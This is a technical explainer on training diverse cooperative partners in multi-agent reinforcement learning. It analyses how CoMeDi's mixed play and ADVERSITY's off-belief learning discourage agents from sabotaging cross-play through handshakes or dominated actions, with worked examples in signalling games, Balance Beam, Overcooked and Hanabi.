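Under a plain cross-play penalty, an agent can safely use a misplaced plate that nobody has moved as a cue for sabotage, because it appears only in cross-play. Sarkar and colleagues add a third kind of training episode, mixed play, in which the plate can also sit unmoved but dishes still earn a reward, so sabotaging on that cue can lose reward. They call the full method CoMeDi, short for "Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity".

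### One episode of mixed play

A mixed-play episode uses two policies, the new partner in training and one frozen partner from the existing population. It runs as follows:

1. Draw a random switch time between step 1 and the end of the episode, with every step equally likely.
2. Before the switch, flip a coin for each player at every step to decide whether the new or the old policy chooses that player's action.
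3. Throw these early steps away. The new policy does not learn from them, and their points do not count.
4. After the switch, let the new policy control both players, treat the current state as the start of a game, and reward points as in ordinary self-play.

In the example in Sarkar and colleagues' slides, the episode begins with one step of self-play, two of cross-play and another of self-play, then continues as rewarded self-play to the end. The players get no notice of the switch.

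In the plate example, suppose the blue cook makes its handshake, and the coin flips then give the other cook's next few moves to the old policy, which ignores the plate. After the switch, both cooks follow the new policy, but the handshake has already failed. If the new policy stops helping whenever the plate is unmoved, the pair makes no soup for the rest of the episode and loses reward it could have earned.

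The procedure needs only ordinary play from the start of the game, so it works even if the researcher cannot set the simulator to a chosen state. It also extends to larger teams, with a separate coin flip for each player at each step.

### The loss and the old partner

To train the nth partner, CoMeDi minimizes

Loss(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α · J(πₙ, π\*) − β · J_M(πₙ, π\*).

The first two terms are the familiar objective with its sign reversed. J_M is the expected score in mixed play, counting only the steps after the switch, and β is its weight.

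The old partner π\* is the member of the population most compatible with the new partner. To find it, the algorithm plays a fixed number of games between the new partner and each existing one, then picks the existing partner with the highest average score. It repeats this at every training iteration, so π\* can change as the new partner learns. Cross-play and mixed play use the same π\*.

The earlier formula for when bad play pays, L(αx − s), now has one more term. As before, L is the cost in points, and s and x are the fractions of self-play and cross-play episodes in which the situation arises. Let m be the fraction of mixed-play episodes in which the situation arises after the switch or is already present when it comes. The change is then

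L(αx − s − βm).

For a cue that never occurs in self-play, s is zero, so sabotage stops being worthwhile once βm exceeds αx. At α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the cue only has to occur more than half as often in mixed play as in cross-play. This assumes that bad play loses the same number of points in both, which is only roughly true. Mixed play leaves fewer steps in which to lose points, but two copies have more points to lose than a mismatched pair.

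### The signalling game with mixed play

In the two-round signalling game, the team scores 1 if both play A, 0.8 if both play B, 0 if they differ and −1 if either quits. The existing partner shows the signal a and always plays A. Because there are only two rounds, the switch has to come after the signals and before the play.

Take a new partner that always shows b. In mixed play, each player shows b if the coin picks the new policy and a if it picks the old one, so the signals differ in half of the episodes. The new policy then plays round 2 in both seats. At α = 1, the four candidates compare as follows, with the objective equal to the loss with its sign reversed:

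| Candidate | Mixed-play score | Objective | At β = 0.5 | At β = 2 | At β = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saboteur:** plays A if signals match, quits if they differ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Switcher:** plays A if signals match, B if they differ | 0.9 | 1 + 0.9β | 1.45 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| **B-player:** always plays B | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8β | 1.2 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| **Copy:** shows a, always plays A | 1 | β | 0.5 | 2 | 12 |

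The saboteur gains nothing by refusing only in the one case where it needs to, when it has shown b and seen a. Whenever the signals differ, one of the two players has shown b and seen a, and one player quitting is enough to bring the score to −1.

If the new partner quits in that position instead of playing B, the cross-play score falls by 1, so the penalty adds one point. But quitting also changes the score from 0.8 to −1 in half of the mixed-play episodes, which lowers the average mixed-play score by 0.9. Quitting is therefore worse than playing B once β exceeds about 1.11. Playing A instead of B would raise the mixed-play score by 0.1, but it would also raise the cross-play score by 1, for which the penalty subtracts one point. Behaving like a copy is therefore better than playing B only when β exceeds 10. For other penalty weights α, the two limits are about 1.11α and 10α.

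Between these limits, the switcher does best. It still distinguishes the old partner from its own copy, but it plays B with a stranger instead of quitting. In this game, mixed play stops the partner from sabotaging but not from recognising strangers.

A population trained with mixed play can therefore look more varied than it is. Suppose the players can also show the signal c. A third partner could show c, play A with its copies, play B when it sees a, and play A when it sees b. It scores 1 in self-play, 0 with the existing partner, which plays A, and 0 with the switcher, which plays B when it sees an unfamiliar signal. No partner quits, but all three play A in self-play and differ there only in the signal they show.

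### Setting the two weights

Sarkar and colleagues advise starting from the training settings that work best for ordinary self-play in the same game. To choose α, they set β to zero and find the lowest α above which further increases do not noticeably raise the self-play score or lower the cross-play score. They then choose β so that the average mixed-play score is slightly less than half the self-play score. They suggest defaults of α = 0.5 and β = 1.

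The target is one half because the random switch leaves the new policy an average of 99.5 steps in a 200-step episode. If the new policy can play well from whatever state it inherits, it should earn about half its full-game score. A much lower score means that it plays badly from some of those states.

This check can reveal a β that is too low but not one that is too high, because a copy of the old partner would also continue smoothly after every switch and pass. The cross-play score therefore has to be checked as well.

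The rule for α also has a weakness, because it relies on cross-play scores measured when nothing discourages sabotage. In the signalling game with β = 0, the saboteur is the best candidate for every positive α, so the rule could settle on a very small value. If it settled on 0.05, copying the first partner would become the best choice once β exceeded 0.5, so the default β of 1 would produce a second copy. Sarkar and colleagues recommend also watching for signs of sabotage in games where they are recognisable.

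### The Balance Beam experiment

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed play in a small game designed to bring out handshakes. Two players start at random positions on a line of five spots. Both move at the same time, one or two spots left or right, and neither may stay put. After each move, the team loses 0.2 points for every spot of distance between the players and gains 1 point if they share a spot. If a player steps off the line, the game ends and the team loses 1 point for each remaining move, including the current one. A game lasts two moves, and the players see the result of the first before they make the second. The best possible score is 2 and the worst is −2.

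Conventions matter when the players can meet in more than one place. Players on spots 3 and 4, for example, can meet on spot 2 or on spot 5. If one heads for 2 and the other for 5, they end up three spots apart and lose 0.6 points. The researchers wrote two simple agents to stand in for human partners. When two meeting spots are tied, one agent goes left and the other goes right.

The players' positions can serve as a handshake here, without a separate signal. Copies of a perfect team always share a spot after the first move, so if the players are on different spots, one of them must be a stranger. A policy that can distinguish the second move from the first could respond by stepping off the line, without lowering its self-play score. Mixed play penalizes this response because it can put two copies on different spots before the second move. From any two positions on the line, both players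 can reach at least one common spot, so stepping off would turn a possible gain of 1 into a loss of 1.

The first partner came from ordinary self-play and reached the perfect score of 2. It scored 1.368 with the right-biased agent and 0.384 with the left-biased one, so a useful second partner would lean left. The researchers trained the second partner with α = 0.3 and four values of β:

| β | Self-play score | Score with first partner | Games in which a player steps off | Perfect games with first partner | Score with left-biased agent | Score with right-biased agent |
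|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| **0.25** | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| **0.5** | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| **1** | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

Without mixed play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of the cross-play games. At β = 0.25 this no longer happened, but the partner still fell short of a perfect self-play score, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to poor moves that lower the cross-play score. Results were best at β = 0.5, which gave perfect self-play and the highest score with the left-biased agent. At β = 1 the second partner followed the same course as the first in 24% of their games, a sign that the weight was too high.

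Two partners that are meant to be incompatible can still have a cross-play score of 0.2, because in 12 of the 25 possible starting positions there is only one spot that both players can reach, so all perfect teams open with the same move.

Sarkar and colleagues conclude on their poster that tuning the mixed-play weight eliminates handshakes in this game. The evidence supports a narrower claim about thrown games, because the table counts only those (as steps off the line). It would not include a partner that recognised a stranger and then headed for a different spot, as the switcher does in the signalling game.

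If the two hand-written agents are equally likely to turn up and each plays with whichever generated partner suits it better, the first partner alone averages 0.876. Adding a second partner raises the average to 1.248 if that partner was trained without mixed play, and to 1.376 if it was trained at β = 0.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the cross-play penalty, even with some sabotage. A pair trained with a statistical measure of diversity averages 1.080.

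The partner trained with mixed play at β = 0.5 scores 1.94 on the plain objective, self-play minus 0.3 times cross-play, while the partner trained directly on that objective scores 1.73. Training without mixed play therefore found a poor solution to the plain objective. Mixed play gives the new partner extra practice in self-play, often from unusual positions, which may explain part of the gain.

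The same pattern appears in Overcooked, where Sarkar and colleagues trained populations of eight with β = 0 and β = 1. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the partners' average scores ranged from 2.75 to 4.56 dishes without mixed play and from 4.92 to 5.99 with it. A handshake by itself should take only a few steps, so removing it is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

The Balance Beam experiment is also very small. Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.008, which is what a single deterministic policy would produce if it played once from each of the 25 starting positions. In that case, 16% is four starting positions and 24% is six, and another training run could give a different best β. A larger test points the same way. In the rendezvous task where agents can end an episode by leaving the arena, Loo and colleagues found that agents left in 59% of cross-play episodes with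 LIPO and 9% with CoMeDi.

### Lost diversity and extra computation

The right β depends on the game. A β of 1 was too high in Balance Beam, but Sarkar and colleagues used that value in Overcooked, with a larger α.

A high β also works against conventions that are different but score lower. The B-player in the signalling game follows a convention that the existing partner lacks, yet the copy overtakes it once β passes 4, because β rewards the score a second time. Each point a convention scores below the best one therefore counts for more.

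Loo and colleagues' results in five Overcooked kitchens fit both some loss of diversity and a reduction in sabotage. Their LIPO populations averaged 8.95 dishes in self-play and 1.32 in cross-play, and their CoMeDi populations averaged 9.35 and 2.80. The largest cross-play difference was in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where LIPO scored 1.76 dishes and CoMeDi 6.80. Wang and colleagues point out that each cook there has everything it needs in its own half of the kitchen, so agents can do well without coordinating. Different conventions alone would hardly bring the score down to 1.76, so the higher score is probably a more accurate measure of how well agents with different conventions play together.

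Mixed play adds little computation compared with what cross-play already requires. With m existing partners, Loo and colleagues count m batches of episodes per training iteration for LIPO and m + 1 for CoMeDi. The extra batch is inefficient because the algorithm discards about half the steps in it. Sarkar and colleagues also train a separate network to predict scores for each pairing, or 64 networks for a population of eight, but mixed play adds none because it shares the self-play networks.

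Researchers still use the method despite these drawbacks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) generates some of its teammates with CoMeDi at α = 1. It collects four kinds of episode for each new partner, including separate kinds for producing the mixed states and for continuing play from them.

### Situations that mixed play misses

Mixed play discourages sabotage only in situations that it produces, and coin flips at every step are an unreliable way to reproduce a real cross-play game. An exact match requires one seat to follow the new policy and the other to follow the old one at every step where the choice matters. If it matters for both players at five steps, the chance of a match is about 1 in 500, and at ten steps it is about 1 in 500,000. These low odds are not a problem when the cue for sabotage is as simple as an unmoved plate,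 because many mixtures can produce it, but they would be a problem if the policy reacted to a long record of unfamiliar behaviour.

Wang and colleagues call the importance of these mixed starting states "questionable". The 2026 benchmark describes a different version, in which the partner is drawn once per episode, so about half of the starting states would come from unbroken cross-play.

Mixed play also involves only the most compatible old partner. If the new partner learns to sabotage its games with one member of the population and scores zero with it, that member is no longer the most compatible. Mixed play then stops visiting the situations that member creates, and nothing in the loss corrects the sabotage.

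Signals that carry no penalty cause another problem, which Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. Mixed play relies on players losing reward when they repeat a handshake. Otherwise, two copies can identify each other again after the switch. Suppose the signalling game has k rounds of signals before the final play, with the switch equally likely after each of them. A saboteur that shows b every time and reacts only to the last pair of signals gets caught only if the switch comes after the last signal round. To remove the incentive to quit at α = 1, β has to exceed 1.11k, which is about 11 for ten rounds. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary signals from the game or penalizing them. A penalty too small to deter a single handshake may be enough here, because the saboteur incurs it in every round.

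Sabotage that does not depend on recognising the partner is beyond the reach of mixed play altogether, as Lauffer and colleagues argue.

Mixed play is also harder in games with hidden information, because the new policy has to take over mid-game. Wang and colleagues note that this is straightforward when a policy can see the full state, but that agents usually need memory when they can't. In Hanabi, a player who takes over after the switch inherits hints from two conventions. If "blue" means "play" in the new convention and something else in the old one, the player cannot tell which meaning applies, and an honest partner may lose points for following its own convention. Sarkar and colleagues do not expect CoMeDi to compete in Hanabi with ADVERSITY, which uses the hidden cards.

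## How does off-belief learning keep an agent from exploiting its partner's identity?

ADVERSITY, which Cui and colleagues designed for Hanabi, builds on off-belief learning, the method that produced the OBL repulser. Whenever ADVERSITY changes the partner, it also changes the assumed meaning of inherited hints, which avoids the problem these hints cause in mixed play.

### How a green hint becomes a private signal

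Suppose Alice and Bob train together by self-play. Alice hints green, which points out some of Bob's cards but not his oldest one. If Bob considers only the literal meaning of the hints and the visible cards, his oldest card is playable with probability 0.3.

Early in training, both play almost at random, and by chance Alice hints green on 60% of the turns when Bob's oldest card is playable and on 40% of the turns when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a green hint then raises the probability that the card is playable to

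0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39.

Bob now does slightly better if he plays his oldest card after a green hint. The more often he does so, the more Alice gains by hinting green when that card is playable. Once she hints green 90% of the time when it is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, a green hint means the card is playable with probability 0.79. "Green" has come to mean "play your oldest card", although the hint was about other cards. In another training run, the same accident could happen with blue.

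### Trying each move on redrawn cards

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) breaks this loop on Bob's turn. The method evaluates his action as if a fixed policy, π₀, had made all the earlier moves and the policy in training, π₁, will make the later ones. In the basic version, π₀ acts at random. A random player is no more likely to hint green when Bob's oldest card is playable than when it isn't, so the probability stays at 0.3.

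Training on one of Bob's turns works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob play a real game with π₁, and Bob chooses an action.
2. A belief model, trained on games played by π₀, draws a new hand for Bob that fits what he has observed.
3. A simulator applies Bob's action to the new hand and records the reward, r′ₜ.
4. Alice, who can see the new hand, replies according to π₁, and the simulator records the reward r′ₜ₊₁.
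5. Training moves the estimated value of Bob's action toward r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ²V(τ′ₜ₊₂).
6. The real game continues with Bob's action, but training ignores the real reward.

V(τ′ₜ₊₂) is the estimated value of Bob's next turn in the simulated game, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Steps 2 to 5 form a fictitious transition.

If Bob plays his oldest card after a green hint, he succeeds in 30% of the redrawn hands, no matter how often Alice's habit made the play succeed in real games. So he doesn't learn to treat green as a signal, and Alice gains nothing by using it as one. Bob can still use the hint's literal content, because every redrawn hand has green cards in the places Alice pointed out. If any green card would be playable, he still learns to play one of those.

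In ordinary self-play, the best way to read hints depends on how the partner gives them, and vice versa, so many different pairs of habits can be stable. Off-belief learning fixes the reading in advance, so we can compute the value of every action by working backwards from the last turn. Hu and colleagues prove that this leads to a single policy for a given π₀.

### Conventions that grow from literal meanings

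An agent that takes hints only at face value misses useful information. Off-belief learning adds this information in levels: a level-2 player assumes that a level-1 player made the earlier moves, a level-3 player assumes that a level-2 player made them, and so on. A level-1 player has a reason to point out playable cards, so a level-2 player can infer that a hinted card is probably playable before the hints prove it.

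In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran off-belief learning five times in two-player Hanabi. Pairs of agents from different runs averaged 21.50 at level 1, 24.10 at level 3 and 23.99 at level 5. The level 5 average was only 1.28% below the self-play score, a far smaller drop than Forkel and colleagues' ordinary agents showed. The five runs shared the same code, and Wolski and colleagues tested only Other-Play, so it remains open whether independent implementations of off-belief learning would agree as closely.

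In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how far agents at each level depart from literal readings of hints. They calculated each played card's probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted the actual failure rate from the average. This gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Level-5 agents made plays that looked riskier but failed less often. The average literal failure probability rose from 7.8% at level 1 to 24.1% at level 5, while the implied actual failure rate fell from about 6.2% to about 2.4%.

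The gap measures more than conventions. A partner who chooses to hint playable cards produces a positive gap even if the other player reads the hints literally. Even random hints can reveal a little extra information, because a hint must point out at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. In Fukushima and colleagues' simulations, this effect was only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points.

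### ADVERSITY's two kinds of transition

Off-belief learning produces one way of playing, whereas ADVERSITY aims for one that differs from a given repulser. In the real game, both seats still follow the new policy. For each action, the algorithm makes a random choice between two kinds of fictitious transition:

- **Ordinary, with probability 1 − λ:** the hidden cards come from the belief model of the level below, a copy of the new policy makes the next move, and the rewards count as usual.
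- **Repulsive, with probability λ:** the hidden cards come from the repulser's belief model, as if the repulser had made every earlier move. The repulser makes the next move, and both rewards change sign.

The value of action a after history τ is the weighted average of the two:

Q(τ, a) = (1 − λ) · E₁[ r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ²V(τ′ₜ₊₂) ] + λ · E₂[ −r′ₜ − γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ²V(τ′ₜ₊₂) ]

E₁ is the average over ordinary transitions and E₂ the average over repulsive ones. In both, r′ₜ is the reward for the agent's own action and r′ₜ₊₁ the reward for the other player's reply. V(τ′ₜ₊₂) is the average of Q over the actions the new policy might take on its next turn. V has a plus sign in both brackets because the algorithm makes a fresh random choice at that point. Cui and colleagues call Q a difference value because it subtracts rewards earned with the repulser from rewards earned with a copy.

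Cui and colleagues train seven levels for each new agent. The probability λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level to a minimum of zero, giving 0.25, 0.17, 0.09, 0.01, 0, 0 and 0. The level 1 agent interprets ordinary transitions as if a random player had made the earlier moves, which limits its skill, and the higher levels improve on it. Because λ is zero in the last three levels, they are plain off-belief learning with nothing pushing them away from the repulser. Cui and colleagues expect them to stay different from it because each level inherits how it interprets hints from the level below.

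### Why recognising the partner brings no reward

Under a plain cross-play penalty, as in Cui and colleagues' baseline, an agent can infer the sign of the reward from earlier moves. ADVERSITY chooses the sign at random, independently of the history, so after any sequence of moves the next two rewards count positively with probability 1 − λ and negatively with probability λ. Knowing exactly who made the earlier moves therefore wouldn't help an agent predict the sign.

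Suppose an action loses L points whichever hand the belief model draws. Its contribution to the value is

−(1 − λ)L + λL = −(1 − 2λ)L.

This is negative for any λ below one half. The agent bears half of the loss at level 1 and 98% at level 4. Playing a card that the hints show to be useless is such an action, because the card fails in every hand that fits the hints. If the failure loses a life instead of points, it lowers V, which has a plus sign in both kinds of transition.

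An action can gain from the penalty only if its result depends on whose convention applies. Suppose Alice wants Bob to play a card, her copies understand both colour and rank hints, and the repulser responds only to rank hints. If γ is 1 and the card is worth one point, a rank hint is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 at level 1, because either partner would play the card. A colour hint is worth 0.75, because only a copy would play it. The agent therefore learns to prefer colour hints and has no reason to lose on purpose. However, Lauffer and colleagues argue that a game with a single observation can defeat ADVERSITY too.

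### A guessing game

A small made-up game illustrates both parts of the method. The first player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and sends the signal a or b. The second player sees only the signal, then either guesses how the coin landed or quits. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess 0, and quitting −1.

Ordinary self-play learns either "a means heads" or "b means heads", depending on chance. Plain off-belief learning scores only one half. A random player's signal carries no information, so the level-1 guesser ignores it. The first player then has no reason to prefer either signal, and if it chooses at random, the level-2 guesser can't infer anything from the signal either.

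Now add a repulser for which a means heads and b means tails. At λ = 0.25, the second player's options after seeing b have these values at level 1:

| Action | Average reward in ordinary transitions | Reward in repulsive transitions, before the sign change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guess heads** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| **Guess tails** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| **Quit** | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The second player learns to guess heads after b and, by the same calculation, tails after a. A first player who sees heads then gets 0.75 for showing b and −0.25 for showing a. The new team has learned the reverse of the repulser's convention, so it scores 1 with copies of itself and 0 with the repulser. Level 2 starts from the belief that b means heads, so the new convention lasts even after λ falls to zero.

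In ordinary self-play, the signals get their meanings by chance, but here the repulser's convention determines them. With only two signals, that convention can be reversed in just one way. If the players had a third signal that the repulser never used, there could be several equally good alternatives, and separate runs might learn different ones.

### Results with four repulsers

Cui and colleagues trained three ADVERSITY agents against each of the four repulsers they also used for the baseline. Each average below has the three individual scores after it in brackets:

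| Repulser | Self-play score | Score with repulser | Score between separate runs | Known unplayable cards per game with repulser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank Bot** | 24.22 | 1.94 (2.18, 1.56, 2.07) | 24.09 (24.04, 24.22, 23.99) | 0.06 |
| **Color Bot** | 24.03 | 2.98 (3.53, 4.28, 1.12) | 10.93 (8.67, 21.15, 2.97) | 0.10 |
| **Clone Bot** | 23.94 | 7.48 (4.88, 10.62, 6.94) | 21.38 (20.28, 22.24, 21.61) | 0.05 |
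| **OBL** | 24.11 | 9.07 (1.67, 20.00, 5.53) | 8.33 (2.17, 8.86, 13.96) | 0.09 |

The sabotage measured in the baseline has almost disappeared. The highest count of unplayable cards is less than a tenth of the baseline's lowest. The self-play scores are also slightly higher.

The agents trained against Rank Bot are the clearest success. All three use colour hints to indicate playable cards, and they play almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. But they score about 20 with Color Bot and OBL, so their convention is new only compared with Rank Bot's. Each agent trains against a single repulser, and nothing in the method stops it from repeating a convention that another agent already has.

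The evidence for diversity is weaker with the other repulsers. The average scores are 7.48 with Clone Bot and 9.07 with OBL, although Cui and colleagues describe the scores with the repulsers as very low. One of the three agents trained against OBL scores 20.00 with it, so that agent is still largely compatible with the policy it was supposed to avoid.

Cui and colleagues also conclude that ADVERSITY agents are reproducible across runs, but they acknowledge when reporting the scores that this holds for only two of the four repulsers. Among the agents trained against Color Bot, one pair scores 21.15 and another 2.97. In principle, the backward calculation behind off-belief learning should give one answer here too, once the repulser and the belief models are fixed. The disagreement may come from learning errors or from several alternatives that are almost equally good.

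Their claim that performance declines gracefully with unfamiliar partners also has an exception. One agent trained against OBL scores between 0.44 and 5.33 with 14 of the 15 other agents in the comparison. Few unplayable cards are played in those games, which suggests that the agent isn't sabotaging them. Cui and colleagues found that agents trained against OBL discard their last card to tell the partner to play, which could easily confuse a partner who doesn't know the signal.

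### Belief models on unfamiliar histories

The repulsive transition uses the repulser's belief model to estimate which cards are likely after a given history. That model was trained on the repulser's own games, but ADVERSITY applies it to games played by the new agent. If the new agent gives a hint that the repulser would never give in that situation, Bayes' rule leaves the card probabilities undefined, and the neural network's estimate is a guess. Training pushes the new agent away from the repulser's habits, and so toward the histories where these estimates are least reliable.

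*Off-Team Learning* examines a similar problem in plain off-belief learning, where each belief model is trained on one level's games but used on the next level's. To make the problem worse, the researchers reduced the number of lives to two and let impossible hands, which the program normally rejects, enter the training data. The belief model then produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns, and level-1 agents from different runs had an average score of 16.71. When half of the belief model's training games came from the next level's play, the figures rose to over 99.5% and 21.15. In the standard game, the researchers broadened the training of both the policies and the belief models, but the gain at level 5 was much smaller, from 23.99 to 24.30.

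For ADVERSITY, Cui and colleagues drew up to ten hands per transition and used the first that fitted the visible cards. They discarded the transitions where none fitted, which were fewer than 1%. This check excludes impossible hands, but not hands that are very unlikely under the repulser's convention.

### Requirements, costs and excluded conventions

Cui and colleagues designed ADVERSITY for turn-based games in which everyone sees each action. Unlike mixed play, the method also needs hidden information it can redraw, a simulator that can start from a redrawn state, and a belief model for each policy whose past moves it must interpret.

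Cui and colleagues say the main limitation is the amount of computing required. Each policy trains for three million gradient steps, with 6,400 games running in parallel. One new agent takes seven such policies and about as many belief models, so the twelve agents in the table required 84 policies. They trained levels 1 to 4 first and the rest afterwards because they didn't have enough computing power to train all seven at once. Training each new agent against earlier ones could produce a larger population, but they did not test this.

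By design, the method also excludes conventions that depend on chance or prior agreement, even though real partners may use them. In the guessing game, two friends who had agreed that a means heads would always score 1, while plain off-belief learning would stay at one half. ADVERSITY reaches such a convention only if the repulser pushes it there. Sarkar and colleagues expect off-belief learning to miss the G convention in Blind Bandits at every level. G rarely succeeds with a random partner, so level 1 chooses S, and each higher level assumes a partner from the level below. They don't consider this a failure by the method's own standard of agreement between runs, but they note that such agreement doesn't guarantee good play with people.

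Human Hanabi players rely on conventions. Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of 26.2 percentage points in games between people on a website whose community publishes a system of conventions. The level-5 agents' gap of 21.7 points is close, but similar gaps don't imply that the agents and people use the same conventions. OBL scores only 15.90 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players and averages 20.77 with copies of itself.

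### Does the method need hidden information?

Sarkar and colleagues argue that ADVERSITY could not solve the handshake problem in games such as Overcooked, where both players see everything, because there is no hidden state to reinterpret. They also note that mixed pairs can reach situations that never occur in self-play, so no reinterpretation could make those situations look like self-play.

They are right that redrawing does nothing in a fully visible game, because the only state that fits the history is the real one. But because the partner is chosen at random, an agent still can't tell whether the next reward will be positive or negative. One example is a turn-based version of the earlier signalling game. After the signals, the first player plays A, plays B or quits, and the second player sees this move before replying. The scores are unchanged, and the repulser always plays A.

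At λ = 0.25, opening with A is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, because both a copy and the repulser reply with A. Opening with B is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, because only a copy replies with B. Quitting is worth −0.5. The new agent therefore opens with B, whatever the signals were. When it moves second and sees A, it replies with A, which is worth 0.5. It has found the other convention without sabotaging anyone, even though the game has no hidden information.

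This result depends on the repulser continuing to play A after it has seen B. If the repulser replied with B, opening with B would be worth only 0.4 and the new agent would choose A. In any turn-based, fully visible cooperative game, each position has one best achievable score, and any two players who always choose moves that preserve this score will reach it together. Policies that play optimally from every position are therefore all compatible, so ADVERSITY can find only conventions that score lower or exploit a partner's mistakes.

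Overcooked is different because both cooks move at the same time, as do the two robots in the corridor. The robots' game can be rewritten as two turns, with the first robot's choice treated as information hidden from the second. If the repulser always steps left, the same calculation as in the guessing game gives the second robot 0.375 for stepping right and 0.125 for stepping left at level 1. The first robot then also prefers right, so the pair learns the other convention. However, this would extend ADVERSITY, because the published method requires each action to be public.

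Situations that occur only in cross-play are a reason to expect brittleness more than sabotage. ADVERSITY's real games are all self-play, so the agent gets little practice in those situations, but it isn't rewarded for playing badly in them either. *Off-Team Learning* reports this kind of brittleness in plain off-belief agents. With 3,200 of Rank Bot's recorded games added to training, the agent lost the last life in about a quarter fewer of its games with Rank Bot. The average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66, but the standard errors of 0.67 and 0.56 are too large to establish an improvement.

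Delayed rewards would probably be a greater obstacle in Overcooked. In a repulsive transition, the repulser makes a single move, and only the rewards for that move and the one before it change sign. A dish delivered 20 steps later has an average weight of 1 − 2λ, which is positive. If the repulser's move ruins that dish, the new agent loses value, so training favours habits that still work when the repulser interrupts them. That would make the agents more compatible, the opposite of the method's aim. Hanabi suits ADVERSITY better because a player can respond to a hint on the next turn. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Sarkar and colleagues report testing ADVERSITY in Overcooked.

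## Can agents sabotage without recognising their partner?

Mixed play and ADVERSITY both make it hard for an agent to work out from earlier moves whether cooperation will be rewarded. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this can't be a complete remedy, because agents can sabotage even in one-move games, which have no earlier moves to learn from.

### A dominated action

In their example, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Both receive the number in the table:

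| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The best pairs are (A, C) and (B, E), which score 1 each. They are incompatible conventions because (A, E) and (B, C) both score 0. Column D is a dominated action because C scores higher whatever the partner does, by 0.1 if the partner picks A and by 1 if the partner picks B.

Suppose the population already contains the partner (B, E), which picks B in the row seat and E in the column seat. The obvious new partner is (A, C). If it switches from C to D, its self-play score falls from 1 to 0.9, but its score in the column seat against the existing partner falls from 0 to −1. Averaged over the two seatings, the cross-play score falls from 0 to −0.5. With a penalty weight of α, the switch changes the training objective by 0.5α − 0.1, so it raises the objective for any α above 0.2.

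The new partner doesn't recognise anyone, since it plays D with its own copy too. It loses a little in self-play in exchange for a much lower cross-play score. The earlier formula for when bad play is worthwhile, L(αx − s), doesn't cover this case because it assumes that bad play loses the same L points in self-play and cross-play. In a one-move game s and x are both 1, so under the formula sabotage would not be worthwhile for any α below 1. Here bad play loses 0.1 points in self-play and 0.5 in cross-play.

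Lauffer and colleagues also describe a four-column game in which each convention has its own dominated action. Row A pays 1, 0.9, −1 and 0, and row B pays 0, −1, 0.9 and 1. They argue that plain cross-play minimization leads both partners to choose the 0.9 option, so each scores 0.9 with its copy and −1 with the other. They expect the same from CoMeDi and ADVERSITY. However, CoMeDi would not produce exactly this pair. It trains its first partner by ordinary self-play, which gives no reason to choose a dominated action, so only the second partner could be a saboteur.

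### Can a larger self-play weight stop it?

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that "No amount of confusion about observation distributions can prevent self-sabotage" in such a game. They are right that confusion alone cannot prevent it, but mixed play also rewards the self-play score a second time, which can be enough to make D unprofitable.

In the pseudocode that Sarkar and colleagues published, at least one unrewarded step comes before the switch to self-play. A one-move game would then leave nothing to learn from, and the mixed-play weight β would have no effect. Suppose instead that the switch can come before the first move. Mixed play is then identical to self-play, and the objective becomes (1 + β) times the self-play score minus α times the cross-play score. At α = 0.5, the candidates compare as follows:

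| New partner | Self-play score | Average cross-play score | Objective at β = 0 | At β = 1 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(A, C)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **(A, D)** | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.15 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| **(B, E), a copy** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A saboteur scores higher than an honest partner when α exceeds 0.2(1 + β). With the suggested defaults of α = 0.5 and β = 1, the saboteur still scores higher, but only by 0.05. The two tie at β = 1.5, and above that the honest partner scores higher. If the cross-play score is the sum over both seatings instead of the average, β has to exceed 4 for the honest partner to score higher.

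Mixed play can therefore work here, but a small change in the game can greatly raise the β it needs. If D's payoff with row A were 0.99 instead of 0.9, β would have to exceed 24. If it were 1, no β would be large enough, because sabotage would not lower the self-play payoff. The required β also rises if players repeat the game many times without seeing each other's choices. The switch then leaves about half the rounds for mixed play, so β has to exceed about 3 instead of 1.5.

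ADVERSITY does better in this game than Lauffer and colleagues suggest, at least if we extend it to simultaneous moves by hiding the row choice from the column player. Let the repulser be (B, E). At level 1, where λ is 0.25 and the assumed row player is random, C is worth 0.375 and D 0.2125, so the agent learns (A, C). At level 2, λ is 0.17 and the column player expects row A, so D is worth 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.17 = 0.917 and C only 0.83. The level-2 agent therefore sabotages. But D beats C only while λ is above 1/11, and the published schedule lowers λ to 0.09 at level 3 and to zero for the last three levels, so the finished agent plays C. The levels without a penalty were meant to improve skill, and here they also remove the dominated action.

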